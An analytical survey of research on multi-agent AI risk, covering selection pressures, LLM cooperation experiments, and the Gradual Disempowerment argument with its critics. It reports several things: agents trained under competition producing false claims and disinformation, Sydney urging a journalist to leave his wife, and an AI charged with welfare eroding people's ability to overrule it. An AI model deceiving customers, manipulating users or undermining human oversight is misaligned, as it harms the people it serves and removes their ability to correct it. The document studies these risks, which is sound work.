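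Two more factors come from the study of complex systems. One is network effects, where a small change in some agents or in the links between them changes the behaviour of the whole group. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They present this as the spread of falsehoods, but some of the wrong answers may only mean that a rewrite, such as a humorous version for teenagers, had left out a detail.

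Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until they had driven the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.

Emergent agency refers to goals or capabilities that a group of systems has but none of its members has alone. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this part is speculative and that they know of no example among advanced AI agents. The last factor, multi-agent security, covers attacks that work through the links between agents, such as planting a hostile agent in a group to disrupt its cooperation.

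### Selection at two levels

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that determine which characteristics of a system thrive and which disappear. During training, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on some objective, which they compare to the development of a single organism. After training, developers, users and regulators also exert selection pressure by deciding which models to use, copy or ban, and this resembles natural selection among organisms. They consider gradient descent the most noticeable pressure today but think selection after training could matter more in future.

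The two levels can work against each other. For example, a developer could train a model to tell users unwelcome truths, lose those users to a more flattering rival, and then train the next version to flatter.

This use of "selection" is looser than Lewontin's. Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters, so there is no population whose members differ and reproduce at different rates. The looser sense matters less here than in Hendrycks's paper, because Hammond and colleagues don't use it to argue that AI agents will be selfish. They claim only that some pressures can favour bad traits, which is easier to defend and less alarming.

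The report also distinguishes selection from competition. If two firms run trading programs that neither can change for a year, the programs compete and one firm may go bankrupt, but neither program's behavior changes. Selection begins when the losing firm replaces its program with a copy of the winner's. This distinction matters for policy because a regulator could try to change which programs people copy without restricting competition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the report, *New Report*, accordingly lists competition as one source of selection pressure, alongside the repeated release of new versions and continual learning.

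Hammond and colleagues make a related criticism of Hendrycks, that his evolutionary approach mostly concerns competition among firms and states. This fairly describes much of his evidence, though his paper also discusses how agents would treat each other.

The report describes three ways AI systems could develop bad traits. The first is competition during training. Evolution plausibly gave humans some tendency towards vengefulness, aggression and spite, and similar traits could appear in AI systems rewarded for beating others. Suppose an agent can choose between a deal that gives both sides 5 and a deal that gives it 3 and its rival nothing. An agent scored on its own earnings takes the first deal, but one scored on its lead over the rival learns to take the second, giving up 2 to deprive its rival of 5, because that puts it ahead by 3 instead of level.

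Models can also learn habits from human writing and human feedback that make negotiations fail, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss, or judging fairness in their own favour. A model could acquire these habits without ever interacting with another agent, but the report includes them because they cause most harm when agents deal with each other.

The remaining route is co-adaptation, in which agents exploit each other's weaknesses and so force each other to improve. It mainly produces new capabilities. Developers have used it deliberately, as when AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. In a 2019 experiment, agents that played hide-and-seek learned to use tools and to coordinate. In another experiment, an agent learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. The worry is that agents released into the world would keep improving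 in this way towards ends that nobody understands.

Hammond and colleagues suggest trying to reduce the risks by training agents in settings that reward cooperation, testing them against a wide variety of partners, and simulating selection before release. They also list open questions, including whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance. The competition route depends on the answer, so it was still a hypothesis in early 2025.

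### What the catalogue can establish

A taxonomy can show that a danger is coherent and distinct from others, and a good example can show that it is possible, but neither can show that it is likely. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of these risks have not yet emerged, and say that researchers will need new methods to find out how likely and severe they are.

The report's real-world cases, such as the petrol prices, the 2010 flash crash and the Soviet launch system, involved fairly simple programs. Its evidence about advanced models comes almost entirely from games and simulations. Any forecast about advanced agents in real markets therefore assumes that the two kinds of evidence combine, which is plausible but untested.

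Hammond and colleagues say that the categories also overlap, and they list the petrol stations under collusion, selection pressures and emergent agency. This is reasonable for a checklist meant to ensure that nobody forgets a mechanism. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted to rank the factors, since one case can count as evidence for two of them.

Hammond and colleagues also admit a more serious limitation, which is that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents. AI agents could mediate disputes, monitor agreements or spread power more widely than a single dominant system would. In a military crisis, they might take in more information than a human commander and make fewer errors of judgement. Without some estimate of these effects, a government can't use the report to judge whether having many agents would be more dangerous on balance than having few.

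Unlike Hendrycks's paper, the report does not seem to have drawn a detailed published rebuttal. This is weak evidence that it is right, because critics can find little to refute in a list of possible dangers with many caveats. Later researchers have tended to treat it as a research agenda. For example, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it when describing the collective behaviour of large language models (LLMs) as under-explored.

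### Ten generations of donors

The report's evidence on selection among language-model agents comes from an experiment on generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of one model play a game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can benefit from being generous only through its reputation. Donors therefore see how much the recipient last gave, how much that agent's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

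After the last round, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game. The process runs for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average final wealth. If every donor gave everything, half the agents would hold 30 units each after the first round and the rest would hold nothing. Each 30-unit holding would double in each of the 11 remaining rounds to reach 61,440, for an average of 30,720 across all agents. If every donor gave half, the average would be only about 394. Final wealth therefore exaggerates differences in generosity and cannot be read as a percentage.

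Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations on average, while Gemini 1.5 Flash groups made weak gains at best and GPT-4o groups slowly declined. However, Claude groups failed to build up cooperation in two of their five runs. Those two groups had started with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three that succeeded had started at 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a group cannot build up cooperation, though five runs per model are too few to establish one.

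Hammond and colleagues summarise these results inaccurately. They write that Claude populations kept cooperation at around 80–90% across generations, that GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, and that Gemini populations cooperated least, often below 60%. These percentages do not appear in the main text of the original, which ranks Gemini above GPT-4o. Its figures for Claude's first generation are close to one half. The mistake is surprising because Hughes co-authored both works. The case study's title, according to which cooperation fails to evolve, also fits badly with the three Claude groups in which it did evolve.

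Vallinder and Hughes themselves raise a deeper problem. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to become more generous whenever it rewrites a strategy, cooperation will rise even when survival is random. The experiment had no group with random survival, so it can't separate selection from this drift.

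Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which a donor could punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than they had without this option. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer. The effect of allowing punishment apparently depends on the population of agents.

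### Do newer models cooperate?

All three models are now obsolete. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a similar donation game and adds public gossip, an extension that Vallinder and Hughes had proposed. Other follow-ups use different games, so they test the general finding but don't replicate the experiment exactly.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Four newer models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then turned them into code. In simulated populations of 12, the more successful types of strategy multiplied until one had taken over.

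When the types of strategy started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. They won because they scored higher. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round with each other, while its aggressive strategies earned only about 1 against any opponent, because their opponents retaliated. Selection here favoured cooperative agents, as Boudry and Friederich might have hoped, even though no one was choosing them as a breeder would.

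However, the result was fragile. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations, probably because players punished each other for mistakes. When moves could flip and eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 52–77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

The order of the companies had also changed. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that programming skill may account for part of the difference, because each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies.

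*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a larger survey of 25 models in 38 games, suggests that such rankings don't last. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models, with a partial recovery to 48% in GPT-5.4. It rose across generations of Google's models, from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to as much as 57%. The 2024 finding that models differ greatly has held up, but its ranking of them has not, so a company can learn little about the next version's cooperativeness by testing the current one.

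Willis and colleagues studied much larger populations and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated 512 users who each choose a model and tell it to be either "collective" or "selfish". Users tend to copy others whose assistants earn more. The assistants play one of three games in anonymous groups: paying into a public good, paying to avert a shared disaster, or harvesting a common resource. The table shows the share of users who still had collective assistants at the end, and the welfare users achieved on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

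| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of the reason is that each contributor's return shrinks as the group grows. The public goods game doubles each one-unit contribution and splits it equally among the group. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, and so loses nearly the whole unit. Small groups also allow a form of group selection, because some of them will by chance consist entirely of cooperators and do very well.

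Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two studies but doesn't resolve it. A likely explanation is that a player with one opponent can punish that opponent for cheating. In the larger games, players see only how many others cooperated, so they can't single anyone out. If so, the outcome of selection depends heavily on whether agents can be identified, and reputation systems could change that outcome. Willis and colleagues also recommend such systems. They caution that they assume users have no brand loyalty or switching costs, and that their results indicate risks but don't predict what will happen in practice.

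Competition can also support cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents built on two small models, Qwen3 and Phi4, needed both repeated play and competition between groups to keep cooperating. A third model, Cogito, cooperated more overall, perhaps because it understood the game less well. Cooperation within a group may do little for humans, who may be outside it.

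### Competing for customers

The games above test whether agents are generous to each other. Three other experiments are closer to the selection argument because they test whether competition for customers or contracts produces agents that serve people badly.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied selection during training. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and a simulated audience picked the better of two versions. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. Misconduct such as false product claims or disinformation rose in 18 of 20 before-and-after comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

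The study's most striking figure is a 189% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, but the rate went from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and the other model's rate fell. One training method made the Qwen model's sales pitches more deceptive but hardly improved sales, so some of the misconduct may have been a side effect of training and did not help win customers. The results support the claim that competition can favour dishonesty, though the effects were often small.

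In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for work and then rewrote their strategies. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its score on a measure of deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The agents could reflect on why they had lost, so the process is closer to deliberate learning than to natural selection.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility and included the control that Vallinder and Hughes had lacked. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems, differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.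 The agents had no memory, and nobody told them about the payments or the bankruptcies.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output, roughly a short word, cost one unit. A typical starting agent used about 309 tokens and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Prompts calling for silence and speed became more common, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

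In the control market, which replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting prompts may therefore lead to longer and better answers even without selection, the kind of bias that Vallinder and Hughes had worried about. Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens despite any such bias, so selection is the best explanation for the fall.

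This is the clearest demonstration so far of a central part of the selection argument, that a harmful trait can spread even though nobody wants it and no agent intends it. Nobody charged for accuracy or rewarded mistakes, but accuracy fell because longer answers, which tend to be more accurate, cost more in the market. In terms of the Price equation, fitness covaried with brevity, which covaried with error.

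The experiment also shows how easily buyers could have prevented the harm. Its market paid in full for wrong answers, which few real customers would do if they noticed, and in the market with fines the same process had good results. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where customers verify the work, but point out that in some fields customers can't or don't. A client may need years, for example, to discover that an AI adviser's pension plan was careless.

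## The Alignment of Complex Systems group and gradual disempowerment

The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague has studied what might happen if AI made people less necessary, as customers and in most other roles. Customers, for example, can protect themselves by refusing to pay for bad work, but only while sellers need their money.

### One boundary at a time

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group announced its founding in 2022. It belongs to the Center for Theoretical Studies at Charles University, a small institute whose fields range from statistical physics to evolutionary biology and anthropology. A non-profit also supports the group, which lets it offer competitive pay. Its core members were Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak.

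Kulveit began as a physicist studying networks and phase transitions, such as water turning to ice, in which a system's behaviour changes although its molecules stay the same. According to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he then worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and helped model the COVID-19 pandemic. Physicists can often predict how a large system will behave from how its parts interact, while ignoring most of what happens inside each part. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he suggested that the same may hold for AI. Researchers who inspect the circuits of one model are doing something like neuroscience, and he wanted more research resembling sociology.

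The group's founding idea was the "alignment interface", a boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries exist between an AI and its developers, between companies and governments, and between rival countries. Most safety research studies one boundary and assumes that what happens there has little effect on the others. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and rely on it to help with politics afterwards.

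The group thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. If a developer builds an AI that understands people well, persuades them easily and does exactly what it is told, the developer has solved the alignment problem between itself and the AI. But it has also created a tool that could disrupt elections and relations between countries. The group counted Critch and Krueger's research on many people delegating to many AI systems among the work closest to its own.

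A commenter on the announcement objected that the boundary between developers and their AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for it. This is a good reason to put most effort there, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are independent, since solving the hardest problem could still make an easier one worse.

Even a single boundary is complicated, because people want incompatible things. A smoker who is trying to quit wants both to smoke and to stop, and an AI could serve the first wish by fetching cigarettes or the second by hiding them. The group calls such a person "self-unaligned" and points out that many proposals for aligning an AI with its user assume, without saying so, that the user has no such conflicts.

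Kulveit's favourite example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to convince a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute the common view that this was a blatant failure of alignment, but he notes that the journalist probably wanted a juicy story and got one, so the chatbot did serve the journalist's interests, though not Microsoft's interest in good publicity. If developers give an AI conflicting wishes and no rule for settling them, almost anything it does will count as aligned with at least one of them.

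### The firm and its staff

The Alignment of Complex Systems group uses the term "hierarchical agency" for situations in which a collective and its members both act as agents. For example, a firm pursues market share while its employees pursue careers and time with their families. Kulveit borrows a test for agency from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something counts as an agent if it can be described much more briefly by its goals than by its physical parts. A cat chasing a mouse passes easily, as does a firm, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably does not.

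Game theory describes interactions between agents on the same level, such as two firms setting prices. According to Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), there is no comparable mathematics for the relation between a firm and its employees, who shape what the firm does while the firm tries to make them more loyal. Social choice theory, the study of voting, covers only upward influence. It combines members' preferences into a collective decision, which is not an agent and can't want anything from the voters. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions, but they allow too few kinds of interaction.

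He wants a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that an employee, a department and a firm are all modeled as agents with beliefs and goals, including goals about each other. Cults show why this is difficult. Members of a cult approve of what it does, so a model that contains only preferences would represent the group as perfectly harmonious. It would leave out how the cult has changed its members to suit itself and made them less able to act on their own behalf. A good family also has some agency as a group, but it makes its members more capable.

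Kulveit compared the subject to game theory before John von Neumann, and told Filan that the project was "a bit of a moonshot". Hierarchical agency is therefore a vocabulary rather than a theory, and it makes no testable predictions.

Kulveit observed in the interview that firms already do part of their thinking with spreadsheets, and could move more and more of it to AI while remaining recognisably the same firms. At present they have practical reasons to treat people decently, because they depend on human brains. He expected people to lose much of that decent treatment by default as their brains became less useful. Hammond and colleagues could name no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, but Kulveit's concern doesn't depend on one, because it is about existing firms and states replacing human brains with AI.

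### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed this into a full argument that January. The other co-authors were Nora Ammann, also of the Prague group, Deger Turan, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, who had written the 2020 agenda on existential safety with Critch. The paper later appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It applies the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Its argument consists of six claims:

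1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
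5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even to stay alive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none deceived anyone or seized power. They therefore think that aligning individual AI systems won't be enough.

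The argument depends mostly on the second half of the second claim, that it matters whether society needs people. Kulveit and colleagues say this is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people. For the same reason, nobody can test the claim directly, so the evidence has to come from partial cases.

### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Most people get the money they spend by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI can do those too, most income will no longer go to workers unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale, and firms will have less reason to make what workers want.

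Employers would have reasons to switch to AI besides the quality of its work. They can copy an AI for the cost of computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them more attractive. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages today are little evidence against the argument.

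Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. For example, suppose people control 90% of an economy's income and AI systems control 10%, and the human part grows by 3% a year while the AI part grows by 20%. After 20 years people would be about 80% richer, but their share would have fallen to 30%. After 30 years it would be about 8%. The usual economic statistics might not look alarming during this time.

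States depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Their closest evidence for what happens without this need is "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Filan raised Norway and Australia as exceptions. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions before they had the resource wealth, and that he claimed only a tendency. This is a fair defence of the tendency, but it weakens the analogy, because many democracies would also have decent institutions before AI began to provide their revenue.

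The argument about force is stronger. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Replacing them with machines could remove that check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. People could lose control of the law less noticeably. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, it may become so complex that citizens can't understand their own rights without an AI's help.

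Culture has stayed tied to human interests because ideas have always needed human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that harmful ideologies have often spread anyway, but a set of beliefs that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, pass on and consume much of a culture, an idea could thrive without benefiting people. In the milder version of this future, human culture would resemble the Indigenous cultures of North America today, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

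Sydney is their early example of a cultural pattern that machines help preserve. Stories about the chatbot entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly. The example is modest because people did most of the spreading and, according to the paper, little harm resulted.

### How one loss speeds the next

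Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the three systems might keep each other in check, as when states regulate markets, can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens who used to fund the state would now live on its payments. If the state stopped listening to them, they would have no taxes to withhold and no work to refuse. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, while giving voters more direct control would give whatever has misled them more influence over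 the state.

None of this shows whether the systems will make each other better or worse. If influence can spread between them whether or not it benefits people, a healthy state could repair a failing economy just as a failing economy could corrupt the state. One early critic asked why three systems that start out fairly good shouldn't keep each other that way. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that all three face incentives pointing in the same direction: AI companies resist regulation, states race each other, and some people who love their AI companions campaign against the stigma. These incentives are real, but Kulveit and colleagues don't try to compare their strength with that of people's incentives to keep their power.

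### Where the argument needs selection

Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is a selection argument. Firms differ in how much they rely on people, those that rely on people least grow faster, and other firms copy them. The paper applies the same argument to states that compete for military and economic strength, and treats culture as a population of ideas that vary, spread and die out.

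In the gradual disempowerment argument, selection acts mainly on institutions and ideas, so AI systems don't have to become selfish. Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks that people breed AI as they breed dogs, but this leaves the argument largely intact, because a developer that selects only gentle AI systems can still go out of business. In culture, much of the danger comes from selection stopping, because once ideas no longer need healthy people to spread them, nothing weeds out the ones that harm people most.

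Other parts of the argument would hold without any rivalry. In a world with one government and one AI company, no competitor would displace the government if it kept its human police, but its leaders might still prefer police who never refuse an order. The government would also need its taxpayers less once AI produced most of its revenue, and citizens who lived on its payments would depend on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is therefore too narrow in saying that the paper attributes disempowerment to competitive selection among many systems. *The Veto Variable* adds a different route, in which it is rational for a single AI charged with protecting human welfare to erode people's ability to overrule it.

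The distinction affects what could be done. If rivalry drives the change, a country that holds back falls behind unless others hold back too. If the cause is a government's declining need for its citizens, one country could do a good deal alone, for example by keeping people in charge of its police and courts. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human influence with new statistics, limiting what AI may decide or own, and giving people faster democratic procedures and AI delegates to represent them. They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more profit it costs them. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

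### If everyone had a loyal AI

Many critics think the problem would largely disappear if each person had an AI that faithfully served their interests. The AI could warn its user of trouble ahead, invest the user's savings and help negotiate rules that kept people in control. Anyone who ended up powerless would have had many chances to ask their AI what was going wrong.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal AIs might fail to solve problems that need collective action. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree on a treaty, or they might race to make threats that nobody could withdraw. The co-author was unsure, and said the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent at once. The experiments on cooperation among language models give mixed evidence on this, since cooperation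 often won between pairs of agents but mostly collapsed in large groups.

Kulveit replies that AIs inside companies and ministries will serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Critics pointed out that English kings did not lose their power by gradual delegation. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. The monarchy shows that a formal title can outlive real power, but it is a poor example of people losing power without noticing.

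Duvenaud gave the English aristocracy as another example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This counts against the idea that owning today's assets guarantees future influence. However, the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and many of them stayed comfortable.

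Cowen, who had also criticised Hendrycks, made ownership central to his objection in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), another Marginal Revolution post. Developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money, so he expected AI to be decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. He added that any single person is already powerless against a society united against them, which rarely matters because societies rarely unite in that way, and that the paper gives no real argument that AIs would collude against humans. But the paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion, because it is about what happens when everyone follows local incentives. Cowen's point about ownership is better. Kulveit responded that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, which again raises the question of whether the state will still need its citizens. A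 co-author added that a worker who loses a lifetime's savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may not be able to.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a sympathetic critic, praises the point that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive. But the critic finds the argument convincing only if AI systems are misaligned or a small group of people ends up with most of the power, because as long as AIs obey their owners, some human receives the profits. Another co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper answered that misalignment is a weak condition, since today's systems aren't fully aligned, and that the critic had examined the economy in isolation from culture and politics. The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts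 between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks disempowerment could still happen with such AIs. The critic would worry much less about that than about AIs that seek power.

A concentration of power among a few people seems better supported than a loss of power by everyone, because it requires only that some people's labour and votes lose their value. Everyone would lose power only if owners and rulers also lost control of machines that they have strong reasons to control.

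### From lost influence to catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment an existential catastrophe, a term for events that kill humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In their account, losing influence leads to death mostly through the economy. AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on.

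Some early readers thought the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" skipped the hardest steps. They wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people before building more computers. They asked for one concrete story in which every step was plausible and the result was not simply rule by the rich. The paper describes pressures and end states in detail but doesn't contain such a story.

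*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a complete argument would have to show that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Neither automation alone nor a long period of bad government meets this standard.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to fill the gap with a causal chain. Institutions direct resources to whatever attracts attention, so careful human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. They hand more decisions to AI, people lose the skills to make those decisions, and eventually nobody can challenge what the AI decides. The early steps are plausible, but societies can relearn lost skills, so something else would have to make the loss permanent. The best candidate in the original paper is an automated security force that could suppress any attempt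 to reverse course, and that part of the argument doesn't depend on selection.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects instead in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a related account of accumulating AI harms. He argues that feedback in both accounts only makes things worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change. He calls their approach technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts.

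His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He thinks recent hunger strikes against AI, attempts to poison training data, and American screenwriters' campaign for rules on its use foreshadow something larger. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form one political bloc and people it has displaced to form another. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

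This is a good objection to any claim that the process would be smooth, but a weaker one to the claim that it could happen at all. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt and expect AI-assisted policing to make it ineffective. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

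A strike hurts an employer only as long as the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has the best chance early on. But if wages rise before they collapse, people would have the least reason to resist in that same early period.

### Work since the paper

In August 2025, Kulveit (2025) and co-authors published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that bears on both the economic and cultural arguments. They asked language models to choose consumer products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by either people or language models. The models consistently preferred items described by a language model. Kulveit calls this "AI-AI bias" and thinks it would make life hard for people in an economy full of AI agents.

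If AI assistants do much of the world's shopping and reviewing, a preference like this would create a selection pressure in favour of text written by AI, and sellers who wrote their own descriptions would lose business without knowing why. Whether the preference is a bias depends on how much stronger it is in the models than in human readers, who may also find the AI's version clearer. People could avoid the disadvantage by letting an AI write for them, but they would then be handing over one more task.

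By October 2025 the group, now known as ACS Research, was recruiting for three lines of work. Its advertisement, *ACS is hiring*, listed posts in Prague, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One line of work was research on gradual disempowerment itself, which could include economic modelling and historical analysis as well as theory. This research would address the complaint that the original argument lacked worked-out mechanisms. Another was turning high-level ideas about the psychology of AI into machine learning experiments.

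The third was for what the group calls the psychology and sociology of language models, including how models describe themselves and how ideologies spread between AIs. Such experiments could test the cultural part of the argument more directly than Sydney did, by showing whether ideas that pass only between machines gradually stop being useful to people. The mathematical project has also continued. MATS lists theories of "cooperation and kindness across scales" among Kulveit's current interests, and Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* includes kindness, freedom and justice among the values that systems of people and machines should respect.

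## Academic research on evolution, culture and complex systems

University researchers began measuring how people and machines influence each other years before the Prague group advertised for such work. They also built mathematical models of competition between AI developers, and established journals published many of the results. Few of these researchers began their work because they were worried about catastrophe, so it provides a partly independent check on the arguments of those who did.

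### Why some machines become common

In 2019, the people studying how AI systems behave had mostly built those systems themselves, and they mainly wanted to know whether a system did its job. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian et al., 2019) proposed a separate science that would observe AI systems in their surroundings, as biologists observe animals. Its 23 co-authors came from fields as far apart as economics and anthropology, and a few worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Google.

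Researchers borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding the scientific study of animal behaviour. If a social media feed favours angry posts, for example, a researcher could study its mechanism (which signals push a post to the top), its development (how it learned to use those signals), its function (what favouring anger does for the company, and why that makes such feeds more common) and its evolution (which earlier designs engineers built it from).

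Rahwan and colleagues thought computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution. On function, they argued that a behaviour spreads when the institutions using it succeed and others copy it. A profitable trading strategy spreads when its programmers change firms or when rivals reconstruct it by watching the market. A website that doesn't try to hold its users' attention may lose out to one that does. Rahwan and colleagues published this account in *Nature* four years before Hendrycks published his argument. It includes most of the selection process he described, but not his prediction that the surviving systems would be selfish.

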